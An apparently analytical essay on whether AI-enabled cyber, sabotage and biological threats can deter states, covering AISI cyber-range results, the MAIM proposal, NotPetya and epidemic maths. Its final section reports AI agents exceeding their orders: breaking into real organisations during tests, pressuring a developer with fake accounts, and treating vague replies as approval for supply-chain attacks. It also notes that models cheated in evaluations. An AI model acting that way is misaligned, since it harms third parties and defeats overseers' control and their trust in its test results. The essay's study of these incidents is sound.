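The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models in cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks. In one range, The Last Ones, taking over a corporate network requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model failed on Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial control systems, because it got stuck in the office part of the network.

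A newer version of the same model soon completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. It is the closest of these tests to an attack on infrastructure.

AISI also tracks the length of cyber task that models can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which would mean nearly threefold growth in a year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. The tests are now close to the limit of what they can measure, because only six of the tasks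 take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models complete nearly all of them.

AISI therefore built a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. It has stronger security, and its designers did not plant a route for attackers to find. On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The range had taken five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

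OpenAI had already classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model qualifies if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to run commands on the computer running it. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

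The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved none in the hardest category and did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's account, although the two companies may have tested different systems or defined "hardened" differently.

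Irregular also found almost no improvement at evasion, with a success rate of 52 percent for the new model and 51 percent for the old one. This matters for retaliation because a state that wants to keep access for years needs to stay hidden, which is a different skill from getting in quickly.

### What a simulated range leaves out

Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers, but no security team, human or AI, to detect and remove the intruder. AISI had switched off the models' own safeguards. It also turned off one of the main Windows security features, which did not work well in the simulation. The network was small and had no real users, cloud services or old equipment. AISI also accidentally misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

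The models' goal was to obtain one administrator's password data. They didn't have to stay hidden for months, and there was no machinery to damage. Even Cooling Tower is only a simulation, without the spare parts and experienced engineers a real plant would have. AISI reported separately in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so success in a test may not always reflect the skill the test was meant to measure.

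Some omissions make the results understate the danger. A bigger budget or a human guiding the model could improve its performance, and AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says the simulated network may also be more secure than many real ones. He considers it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, though he does not think the test proves that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

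Known attacks have been less impressive than the tests. An unidentified attacker used Claude and GPT models against several Mexican government bodies in 2025 and 2026, including a water utility serving the Monterrey area. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that Claude identified a system linked to the water controls as a valuable target without being told to look for one. The attacker failed to get into the controls, and Dragos found faster use of public methods for attacking industrial systems but no new methods.

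Planning such an attack seems to be easier for AI than carrying it out. Frenos, a company that sells protection against such attacks, asked ten models to plan attacks on simulated water and power systems, and the three best produced workable plans about 90 percent of the time. However, Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* notes that the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have.

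The new evidence seriously weakens the claim that breaking into a network needs a large team of rare experts. AISI also found that models anyone can download trail the best ones by only four to seven months on cyber tasks, so many more states could soon have this ability. The sceptics' other points hold up better, because no public test has shown that AI can do lasting physical damage at many sites, keep its access hidden for years, or strike at a moment chosen by someone else.

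### Would automation make the damage worse?

Ukraine recovered quickly in 2015 because its grid still had manual switches and people who knew how to use them. A fully automated plant might have no manual controls and no staff on site, and engineers who had never run it by hand would be slow to learn in an emergency. Governments can require companies to maintain the skills for manual operation. Hammer points out that American rules already require gas pipeline operators to rehearse it.

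Automation also encourages companies to buy the same equipment and software. On the night of 11 October 2026, hackers attacked refrigeration controllers in hundreds of French supermarkets from several competing chains. Some units reached 50°C, food spoiled, and a few shops reported fires, according to *AI researcher warns cyberattacks could take down power, banking and water* in Tom's Guide. The hackers could damage so many shops at once because the chains relied on similar controllers. There is no confirmed evidence that the hackers used AI.

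Suppose ten power companies use different control software, and an attack on each has a 10 percent chance of success. On average, one company loses control, and the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion. Now suppose all ten depend on the same AI supplier, and a single attack works either everywhere or nowhere. The average is still one company, but the chance that all ten lose control rises to 10 percent.

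A common supplier may therefore make the worst outcome much more likely without changing *L*, the average in the formula for expected retaliation. But it could also raise *L*, since an attacker could put all its effort into one flaw. As with biological weapons, the deterrent effect would depend partly on how much a government fears an unlikely catastrophe. The attacking state might also use the same supplier at home.

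Suppliers' mistakes can have similar effects without any attack. AI has helped researchers find so many software flaws that companies are hurrying to fix them. American officials have linked rushed updates to failures affecting Microsoft services, air traffic and an internal network at the National Security Agency, according to Adevărul's *„Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești”*. Putting AI in charge of energy systems adds another possible point of failure. The US Department of Energy has built a testbed to measure how AI models for these systems behave under attack or manipulation.

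But automation could also limit the damage. Software can reroute power around a failed substation faster than a person can, and a company can copy a clean version of a control program to a thousand sites in a day. Automated factories could make more spare transformers if they still had electricity. Michael Shanks, the British energy minister, has argued for more local power generation and balancing, so that communities depend less on a single national system. Local generation could keep essential customers supplied while the national system was down, though it would not prevent an attack.

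Automation's effect on *D*, the damage at full strength, will therefore depend on how companies build these systems. Firms save money by cutting standby staff and sharing suppliers, and they bear only part of the cost of a national blackout. Without regulation, they will probably automate in ways that increase *D*.

### Slow sabotage of industry

An attacker could also damage industry gradually, by corrupting designs or degrading output so that the victim blames its own engineers. In the early 1980s the United States learned which Western technology Soviet agents were trying to steal, and arranged for them to get flawed versions. Gus Weiss, an American official who worked on the operation, wrote that defective plans disrupted production at chemical plants and a tractor factory. Stuxnet likewise broke centrifuges for months while Iranian engineers struggled to explain the failures.

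AI could make such sabotage more effective. If many factories relied on the same AI system to design parts or check their quality, an attacker who corrupted it could introduce the same fault into all their products. Inspectors might miss the fault if they used the same system. Sabotage of AI projects would work similarly.

A sabotage campaign that reduced a country's industrial output by 2 percent for five years would deprive it of a tenth of one year's production, a large loss, yet the victim might never notice an attack. But sabotage cannot deter an enemy that does not know about it, just as Iraq's hidden missiles could not. Announcing the sabotage would prompt the victim to look for the fault and remove it. A state might plant faults in advance and trigger them later, but it would have to keep them hidden and working, as with any other pre-positioned access.

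### What would bring the damage to U?

McNamara's later standard for U included the loss of half of Soviet industry. The table shows how much of a year's output a country would lose under different assumptions, ignoring any production it made up later.

| What stops | For how long | Share of annual output lost |
|---|---|---|
| A region with 30 percent of the economy | 1 week | 0.6 percent |
| The whole economy | 1 week | 1.9 percent |
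| The whole economy | 1 month | about 8 percent |
| Half of the economy | 1 year | 50 percent |

Published estimates are close to the top of the table. Almond (2026), in *AI and energy security*, a sponsored article for a British engineering institution, says that a national blackout of more than a few days could cost tens of billions of pounds, which is at most about 3 percent of Britain's annual output. GovAI, a research organisation, has considered a cyberattack that leaves 100 million Americans without power for a week and costs $100 billion. Snyder relays this scenario as grounds for alarm in *Time To Get Prepared?*, but the cost is only about 0.3 percent of annual American output.

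Most people could get through a blackout of a few days, because hospitals have generators and households have some food. After several weeks without pumped water, refrigeration or medicine deliveries, deaths could rise steeply. But no known cyberattack has killed people in large numbers, let alone the tens of millions that McNamara's yardstick implies for a country the size of the United States.

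To cripple a state, an attack would have to do more damage than the country could quickly repair. Suppose it destroys 300 large transformers in a country that has 50 spares and can obtain 10 more each month. Replacing them all would take 25 months. If the country could obtain 60 a month, it would take just over four. If the attack destroyed only 50, the disruption could end as soon as crews installed the spares. The first 50 losses might therefore do little lasting harm, but each one beyond that would lengthen the recovery.

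To reach U, an attacker would therefore need working access to hundreds of important sites at once, and the ability to wreck equipment there that is slow to replace. Manual operation would have to fail, and allies would have to be unable to send enough help. The attacker might also have to strike again during repairs. Ukraine's endurance under bombing suggests that the required damage is very large.

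In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory are more optimistic about retaliation by new means. They suggest that the United States prepare many different ways of striking back, some discovered with the help of AI. They think that constant innovation would probably let it always threaten unacceptable consequences, but warn that this could start an arms race. Having many methods would partly answer Smeets' point that individual cyberweapons expire. However, they don't estimate how much damage the methods would do, and they doubt that AI yet allows small groups to threaten a nation's survival.

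The illustrative sabotage force from the first section had a *D* of 3U but an expected retaliation (*L*) of only about 0.25U. With the other terms unchanged, *D* would have to rise to about 12U for the force to threaten assured destruction. Better AI might instead help the force keep its access and get past defences. If its survival rate rose from 0.4 to 0.7 and its penetration rate from 0.3 to 0.6, *L* would reach about 0.88U with *D* unchanged. All of this assumes that cyberattacks could do 3U of damage, and no cyberattack on the public record has come close to 1U.

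## Does the threat to sabotage a rival's AI deter?

Sabotage too weak to ruin a country might still wreck an AI project inside it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states use the threat of such sabotage to deter one another from seeking dominance through AI. Hendrycks directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and claim that it already describes relations between the AI superpowers.

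### Why a state would fear a rival's project

The argument starts from superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one state had it, that state might invent weapons that upset the nuclear balance, such as sensors that could find submarines or an effective missile shield. If the state lost control of its AI, every country would be in danger. Either way, its rivals would have a reason to stop the project.

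In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025), Wildeford and Delaney doubt that any country would get far enough ahead to dominate the others. China was then only about six months behind the United States. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that September, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, that a short lead could become overwhelming through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. If a recursion made research ten times faster, a country that started one six months before its rival would make five years of ordinary progress in that time.

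*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) points out that governments may fear such an advantage without being sure it is possible. But fear does not always lead to action. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

### From espionage to missile strikes

The proposal includes a ladder of increasingly severe actions against a rival's project.

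| Step | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Watching the developers, their communications and their sites |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing the model, or secretly degrading its training |
| Overt cyberattack | Visibly disrupting data centres or the power plants that supply them |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or their power plants |
| Broader hostilities | Attacking many data centres, or threatening targets unrelated to AI |

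A state would normally start with milder forms of sabotage, which gives its rival a chance to back down. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

They expect the standoff to be temporary, giving states time to develop better ways of checking on one another. They also suggest ways to keep it stable in the meantime. Rivals should explain their escalation ladders to each other, so that neither mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They should build large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the superpowers limited missile defences by treaty in 1972. Inspections could separate dangerous projects from everyday AI services, perhaps using an AI inspector that reports only whether a site complies. States should also keep advanced chips away from terrorists and rogue governments, which might not respond to threats.

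### How MAIM differs from assured destruction

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that bids for dominance can expect rivals to sabotage its AI project, but not to destroy its society. The threat therefore deters mostly by denial, which means convincing the state that its bid would fail. It becomes deterrence by punishment only near the top of the escalation ladder.

Nuclear retaliation follows an attack, but sabotage has to come before the event the saboteur fears, so it depends on a forecast. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this, and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that critics are therefore wrong to demand a second-strike force or reliable attribution, since the risk of sabotage can deter even if nobody could prove who did it. Because sabotage is preventive, the formula for expected retaliation also fits MAIM poorly.

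Sabotage may also work only once, since a developer that discovers it can better protect its next attempt. A state can repeat a physical strike, but each strike risks war.

### Could a rival tell how close a project was?

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that counting chips and data centres is a poor way to measure progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American policymakers with R1, a model that needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors, partly because of better algorithms. A government could also make the opposite mistake, seeing preparations for a national cloud service as a bid for superintelligence and attacking without cause. If both sides feared such an attack, each might want to strike first.

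Inspections would help, but David Abecassis argues in *Refining MAIM* that the plan for getting them is circular. States are supposed to get inspections by threatening sabotage, yet without inspections they cannot tell whether a rival has done anything that would justify carrying out the threat. Abecassis wrote the essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to frontier AI.

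Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They also consider security at most AI companies so lax that capable states can easily spy on them. These are reasonable grounds for preferring MAIM to an unrestrained race, but they answer Arnold less well, because a spy who copies everything in a laboratory may still be unable to tell how soon the laboratory's next model will be dangerous.

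### Where is the red line?

A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Wildeford and Delaney compare these steps to slices of a salami. Abecassis adds that a model built to program better will probably also be better at AI research, and that developers can improve a model considerably after training it. Fully automated AI research would be a clearer red line, but he thinks waiting until then might leave rivals too little time to respond.

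In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja defend that line. They say most projections put months or years between fully automated research and superintelligence, long enough to intervene. They also argue that a red line need not be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid.

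The power grid is a weak comparison for AI development. Everyone would notice a national blackout, even if nobody knew in advance how large a blackout would bring retaliation. There would be no such signal if a laboratory went from automating 80 percent of its research to 90 percent. Rivals may also have left the grid alone because they lacked the ability or a good enough reason to attack it, rather than because they feared retaliation.

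### Would sabotage stop a project or only delay it?

Developers monitor training closely and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Abecassis reports that in two tabletop exercises about an AI race, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects and both carried on more slowly. He had not yet seen even physical strikes stop AI development in a game, though he admits the sample is small.

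Suppose the leading country is six months ahead and sabotage delays it by four months. It is still two months ahead, and if it sabotages its rival and causes an equal delay, its lead returns to six months.

A threat only to sabotage a project must also be very reliable when the prize is large. Suppose a project costs 1 unit and success would be worth 20. A government that weighs expected costs and gains will go ahead unless the chance of losing the project to sabotage exceeds 95 percent. If its rival would also punish any attempt with attacks that do 10 units of damage, any chance above 45 percent would deter it. Wider punishment therefore makes up for unreliable sabotage, but it greatly raises the risk of war. In both cases, a lower chance of sabotage might deter a cautious government.

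Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND raised a related problem. A state that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses the project anyway, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if a state keeps going. The state would have to spend money on protection, and might avoid the riskiest research methods if those were the most likely to provoke an attack. It would also reveal its intentions by ignoring warnings. These would be benefits, but a state that keeps going has been slowed rather than deterred. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would continue regardless of the consequences once it foresaw how its rivals would respond. That response presumably depends on the more dangerous steps of the escalation ladder.

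### What if developers hide or disperse their projects?

Wildeford and Delaney expect that developers could spread training across many sites or move it underground. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that sabotaging large data centres would not stop progress in chips and algorithms, so developers might eventually be able to pass today's frontier without such centres. They conclude that MAIM could slow AI development for a while but probably not halt it permanently.

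The original paper estimates that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that the project would cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Rivals could sabotage it during construction. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years, and that protecting a project against all these threats would slow it down.

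For now, this reply seems mostly right, because the largest projects need too much equipment and electricity to hide easily. But Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that MAIM also requires developers to protect their models well enough to keep them from terrorists, but not well enough to keep out rival governments. A company that improves its security for ordinary reasons could weaken MAIM without intending to.

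### Could a strike start a war?

MAIM assumes that a state cannot deter rivals from attacking its AI project. Wildeford and Delaney question this, noting that the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a severe cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could also promise massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects. A 2022 proposal by Baum and colleagues, which *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes alongside MAIM, would use threats of retaliation to protect essential AI infrastructure so that rival AI powers could coexist. Such threats, if believable, would undermine MAIM.

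Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that if AI projects become very hard to hack, states could threaten them only with missiles, and might fire at the wrong data centre.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a bid for total dominance is itself aggressive, so sabotaging it can be a proportionate form of self-defence. They expect governments to accept this as they come to understand superintelligence. They also argue that a race without agreed limits would be more likely to end in war. Barnett and Scher partly support this comparison, since they rate the risk of war as high both when states threaten sabotage and when the United States races for dominance. They rate it lower when governments regulate AI lightly, as they do now, but they don't expect this to last. A target that regards its project as legitimate may retaliate even if the saboteur calls the attack self-defence.

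### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another strike landed near a third centre, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute's view that this was the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size. Iran confirmed that it had targeted Amazon's infrastructure. The strikes damaged buildings and power supplies, and firefighting caused water damage. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that they also interrupted banking and payments.

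Recovery took much longer than after most of the infrastructure cyberattacks described earlier. At the end of April, AWS expected restoration to take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). In mid-September it said it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three UAE zones (clusters of one or more data centres). Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) adds that AWS planned its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

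However, most AWS customers in Bahrain had moved their work elsewhere before damage to a second zone in April took the whole region offline, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026). AWS had advised customers to leave after the March strikes. An AI developer with copies of its model and enough spare chips could presumably move its work too, though a very large training site would be harder to replace.

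Iran's strikes on AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE confirm that data centres are vulnerable, as MAIM's proponents claim, and that physical damage can last more than six months. They are poor evidence about deterrence, because Iran was retaliating in a war that had already begun and there is no sign that it was trying to stop an AI project from reaching superintelligence. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the American military does use AWS to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, but the military has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its operations.

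The attacks also make one of MAIM's stabilising measures harder to adopt. Emirati officials have hinted that they may put future data centres underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. Under MAIM, rivals might read this as preparation for a bid for dominance, but a country that has just lost data centres to drones has an obvious reason to build new ones underground.

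### Does MAIM describe the present?

No government is known to have adopted MAIM as policy or formally rejected it. The United States is openly pursuing the kind of race that MAIM's proponents warned would provoke sabotage. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), an opinion piece, notes that a November 2025 executive order compared the country's AI effort to the Manhattan Project. In September 2026 Donald Trump dismissed calls to slow down, saying "Whoever wins AI wins."

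*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda by American specialists, recommends a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of American AI, for example by threatening economic sanctions, and says this would fill "a significant gap". Such a strategy would protect AI projects from the attacks that MAIM depends on.

*Superintelligence Strategy* correctly argues that today's AI projects are exposed to sabotage, but vulnerability deters only if governments expect a rival to exploit it. The paper says MAIM needs states to recognise their situation collectively, and Washington's public behaviour gives little sign that the US government recognises it. American leaders may think they are still too far from superintelligence to provoke an attack, in which case the threat could begin to matter later. Abecassis asks why, apart from export controls, nobody yet seems to be threatening or sabotaging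 rival projects to stop AI progress. Some sabotage may be going on in secret, but, as with slow sabotage of industry, it cannot deter a government that does not know about it.

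## Can a state control a weapon that spreads or acts on its own?

A self-propagating weapon, such as a contagious pathogen or a computer worm, keeps spreading without further action by its user, whereas a missile attack on a data centre ends when the attacker stops firing. A small attack could therefore do enormous damage, but the weapon may also reach neutral countries, the user's allies and the user itself. Strategists call harm to the user or its allies blowback. A government that expects severe blowback has a strong reason not to carry out a threat to use such a weapon, and its enemies know this.

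### How far would an epidemic spread?

Epidemiologists measure contagiousness with the basic reproduction number, R0, the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune. If R0 is below 1, an outbreak dies out. If it is above 1, the outbreak can grow into an epidemic, and a standard formula estimates the share of the population, z, that eventually catches the disease:

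z = 1 − exp(−R0·z)

Over the whole epidemic, an average person has R0·z contacts that would pass on the infection, where z is the share of people who eventually catch it. If these contacts happen at random, the chance of having none, and so escaping infection, is exp(−R0·z). When R0 is 2, the average is about 1.6 contacts, so about 20 percent of people have none and the other 80 percent catch the disease.

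| R0 | Share infected if nobody is protected | Share who must be immune to prevent an epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 31 percent | 17 percent |
| 1.5 | 58 percent | 33 percent |
| 2 | 80 percent | 50 percent |
| 3 | 94 percent | 67 percent |

The formula counts infections rather than deaths and assumes that people mix evenly and do nothing to protect themselves. Real epidemics usually infect fewer people than it predicts, because people stay at home or governments close schools. But the formula applies to the attacker's own population as well as the enemy's.

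A user also could not count on causing only moderate damage. As R0 rises from 1 to 1.5, the share of the population infected grows from almost zero to more than half. R0 depends on the organism, crowding, the season and how people behave, so nobody could set it precisely in advance.

Closing the border would help only if almost no infected people got through. In a common simple model where each infected person infects two others on average (an R0 of 2), a single imported case has an even chance of starting an epidemic. With ten separate cases, the chance of avoiding an epidemic is about one in a thousand.

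Even a virus released on private land can spread across borders. In 1952 a French doctor released one on his estate to get rid of the rabbits. Within about two years the virus had killed most of the wild rabbits in France and reached Britain.

### Could a state protect its own people first?

A state might protect its people from a biological weapon by vaccinating them before an attack, and Koblentz knows of no other kind of weapon against which people can be immunised in advance. But if R0 is 3 and a vaccine prevents infection in 80 percent of the people who receive it, a government would have to vaccinate 83 percent of its population to prevent an epidemic, or 83 million people in a country of 100 million. The American smallpox campaign of 2003 reached fewer than 40,000 civilians. Even if half the population were fully immune, about 29 percent of the population would still catch the disease.

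No government could hide a vaccination campaign of that size. Its rivals would learn which disease to prepare for, and might take the campaign as a sign of an imminent attack and strike first. An aggressor could try to limit the warning by vaccinating people shortly before it attacked. But a state that wants a deterrent does not know when war will come, so it would have to keep its people immune for years, which would give its rivals time to develop the same vaccine.

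The organism might also evolve to infect vaccinated people. In late 2021 the Omicron variant of the Covid-19 virus infected many people who had been vaccinated, although the vaccines still protected well against severe illness. Evolution can also make a disease milder, as happened with the rabbit virus in Australia, but a government could not rely on that. Unless the government vaccinated its allies too, it would put them at risk.

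A state could avoid most of these problems by choosing an agent that does not spread from person to person, but the weapon would then lose much of its power.

### Can a threat deter if carrying it out would be irrational?

Governments already treat blowback as a reason to doubt that anyone would use a weapon. Russia claimed that laboratories in Ukraine were working on ways to spread disease through migratory birds. According to *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology*, the US State Department called this absurd because nobody could control the birds' migration so that it endangered Russia but not its neighbours. An enemy could dismiss a threat of biological retaliation for much the same reason.

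In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn imagined an extreme version of the problem, a doomsday machine that would automatically kill everyone on Earth if an enemy crossed a stated line. No sane government would choose that outcome once deterrence had failed, but it could not stop the machine, so an enemy that believed in the machine would have every reason not to cross the line.

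Kahn thought a doomsday machine would be frightening and hard to evade, but rejected it because nobody could control it. A malfunction or a misunderstanding would kill everyone. If the chance of an accident were 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one in fifty years would be about 40 percent.

A pathogen would not work automatically in this way unless a government had handed over the decision to release it in advance. Otherwise, the enemy would have to guess whether that government's leaders would release it. McNamara's original yardstick put U at about a quarter of the population, so killing everyone amounts to only 4U. If the pathogen is certain to survive a first strike and get past all defences, the formula for expected retaliation gives *L* = *a* × 4U, where *a* is the chance of retaliation. *L* then reaches U only if *a* is at least 25 percent. This probably understates the fear,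 because most governments would consider extinction far more than four times as bad as losing a quarter of their people.

As with mirror life, the threat would be most believable from a government that was already doomed, and much less believable as an answer to a blockade or the loss of a province. Nuclear threats have a similar weakness, as the argument over Nitze's scenario showed, but a nuclear state can respond to a limited attack with a single weapon, whereas it cannot limit an epidemic in the same way.

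Schelling suggested that leaders can make a terrible threat believable in a different way, by raising the risk of a disaster neither side wants without deciding to cause it. Nuclear powers do this when they put their forces on alert, and they can lower the risk by standing the forces down. A state could similarly raise and lower the readiness of a biological force, but it could not take back a pathogen that had escaped.

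### NotPetya

The best-documented case of blowback from a self-propagating weapon is a computer worm called NotPetya. In June 2017 attackers hid it in an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian companies used. It resembled ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, but in effect destroyed the data (Fortune, 2018). It also spread between computers without anyone clicking on a link.

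NotPetya hit Ukrainian banks, companies and government offices before spreading to Germany, Italy, Poland, Britain, the United States and Russia, according to ITPro's *NotPetya ransomware*. It also affected radiation monitors at Chernobyl. Craig Williams of the technology company Cisco, quoted by InsideHook, called it the fastest-spreading malware his team had ever seen and said that by the time a company noticed it, its data center was already gone.

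The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military for NotPetya in February 2018, and Russia denied responsibility. The White House called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate" and said it was part of an effort to destabilise Ukraine, according to Government Executive's *White House Threatens ‘Consequences’ for 2017 Russian Cyberattack* (2018). In 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) puts the losses of just three victims at nearly $1 billion.

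The White House estimated the worldwide damage from NotPetya at $10 billion. The Danish shipping company Maersk alone lost about $300 million. Tom Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker writing for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, puts Ukraine's losses at no more than $560 million, less than 6 percent of the total, even though Ukraine had about three-quarters of the infections. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites the security company ESET as saying that 80 percent of the damage was in Ukraine. That figure is hard to reconcile with Johansmeyer's unless ESET was counting infected computers rather than money.

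Russian victims included the oil company Rosneft and the bank Sberbank. Johansmeyer estimates Russia's total losses at about $245 million, but his method is rough. He assumed that Rosneft and Sberbank would have lost the same share of revenue as Maersk and the American drug company Merck, then cut the result by 80 percent because neither Russian company had suffered serious disruption. He admits that any such fraction is arbitrary. Even three times his estimate would be less than 0.05 percent of Russia's annual output.

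Johansmeyer concludes that fears of spillover from cyberattacks are exaggerated. His figures support him on blowback. By his estimate, the worm cost Ukraine about 0.5 percent of its annual output, but it cost Russia, the attackers' own country, less than 0.02 percent. The attackers evidently could not confine the worm to Ukraine, or did not care to.

To ruin Ukraine by costing it half a year's output, NotPetya would have had to do about a hundred times the damage it did. If all the losses had grown in proportion, Russia would have lost about 1.6 percent of its annual output, which it could probably have borne, and other countries would have lost more than $900 billion. Johansmeyer notes that countries outside the conflict made no significant public response to the real attack. They would be much less likely to ignore losses that large.

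### AI agents that exceed their orders

A worm follows its program, even if its makers misjudge where it will spread. An AI agent works out its own steps towards a goal, so it can also attack a target that nobody chose.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* dates the intrusion to 11–13 July and says that OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July. *Humanity’s Promethean Gap with AI* (Csernatoni, 2026) adds that unauthorised communication between agents had been visible inside OpenAI since May, but that the company had not understood its significance. Some agents declined to take part in the attack.

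Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which its models broke into real organisations after a setup mistake left them connected to the internet. It later disclosed a fourth case. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that the models in the first three cases behaved differently. One recognised the systems were real and carried on. Another reached the same conclusion, but then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. The newest stopped by itself, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

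Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July, while running tests with internet access deliberately allowed and some safeguards switched off. According to ITWeb's *AI risk moves from what agents can see*, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, and AISI contained the incident within about an hour. In the worst case, an agent used fake accounts to press a volunteer software developer to accept malicious code. The developer refused, and AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

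AISI then studied this behaviour using other AI models to simulate the internet. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether OpenAI models given difficult cybersecurity tasks, with the safeguards against hacking switched off, would try to plant malicious code in software that was not part of the task. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

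GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. Clearer instructions made the attacks less frequent but did not eliminate them. The main uncertainty is whether the model acted differently because it suspected that nothing was real. The researchers think this may explain some of the behaviour, but they remain concerned.

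### What do the incidents imply for military systems?

These were general-purpose models working on hacking tests, often with safeguards removed, and none of them controlled a weapon. The percentages therefore can't be used to predict how often a military system would disobey. Armed forces could also impose physical limits, such as a battery that restricts how far a drone can fly. OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face attack to agents trying to solve their assigned test, and the incidents don't show that the models were rebelling.

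But the incidents do show that a capable agent may not stop where it is told to. People may also be slow to notice when it goes too far. In October India's computer emergency agency reported that AI agents under test had reached live systems at several Indian organisations. According to The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*, none of the victims had noticed the intrusions, and the AI developers discovered them.

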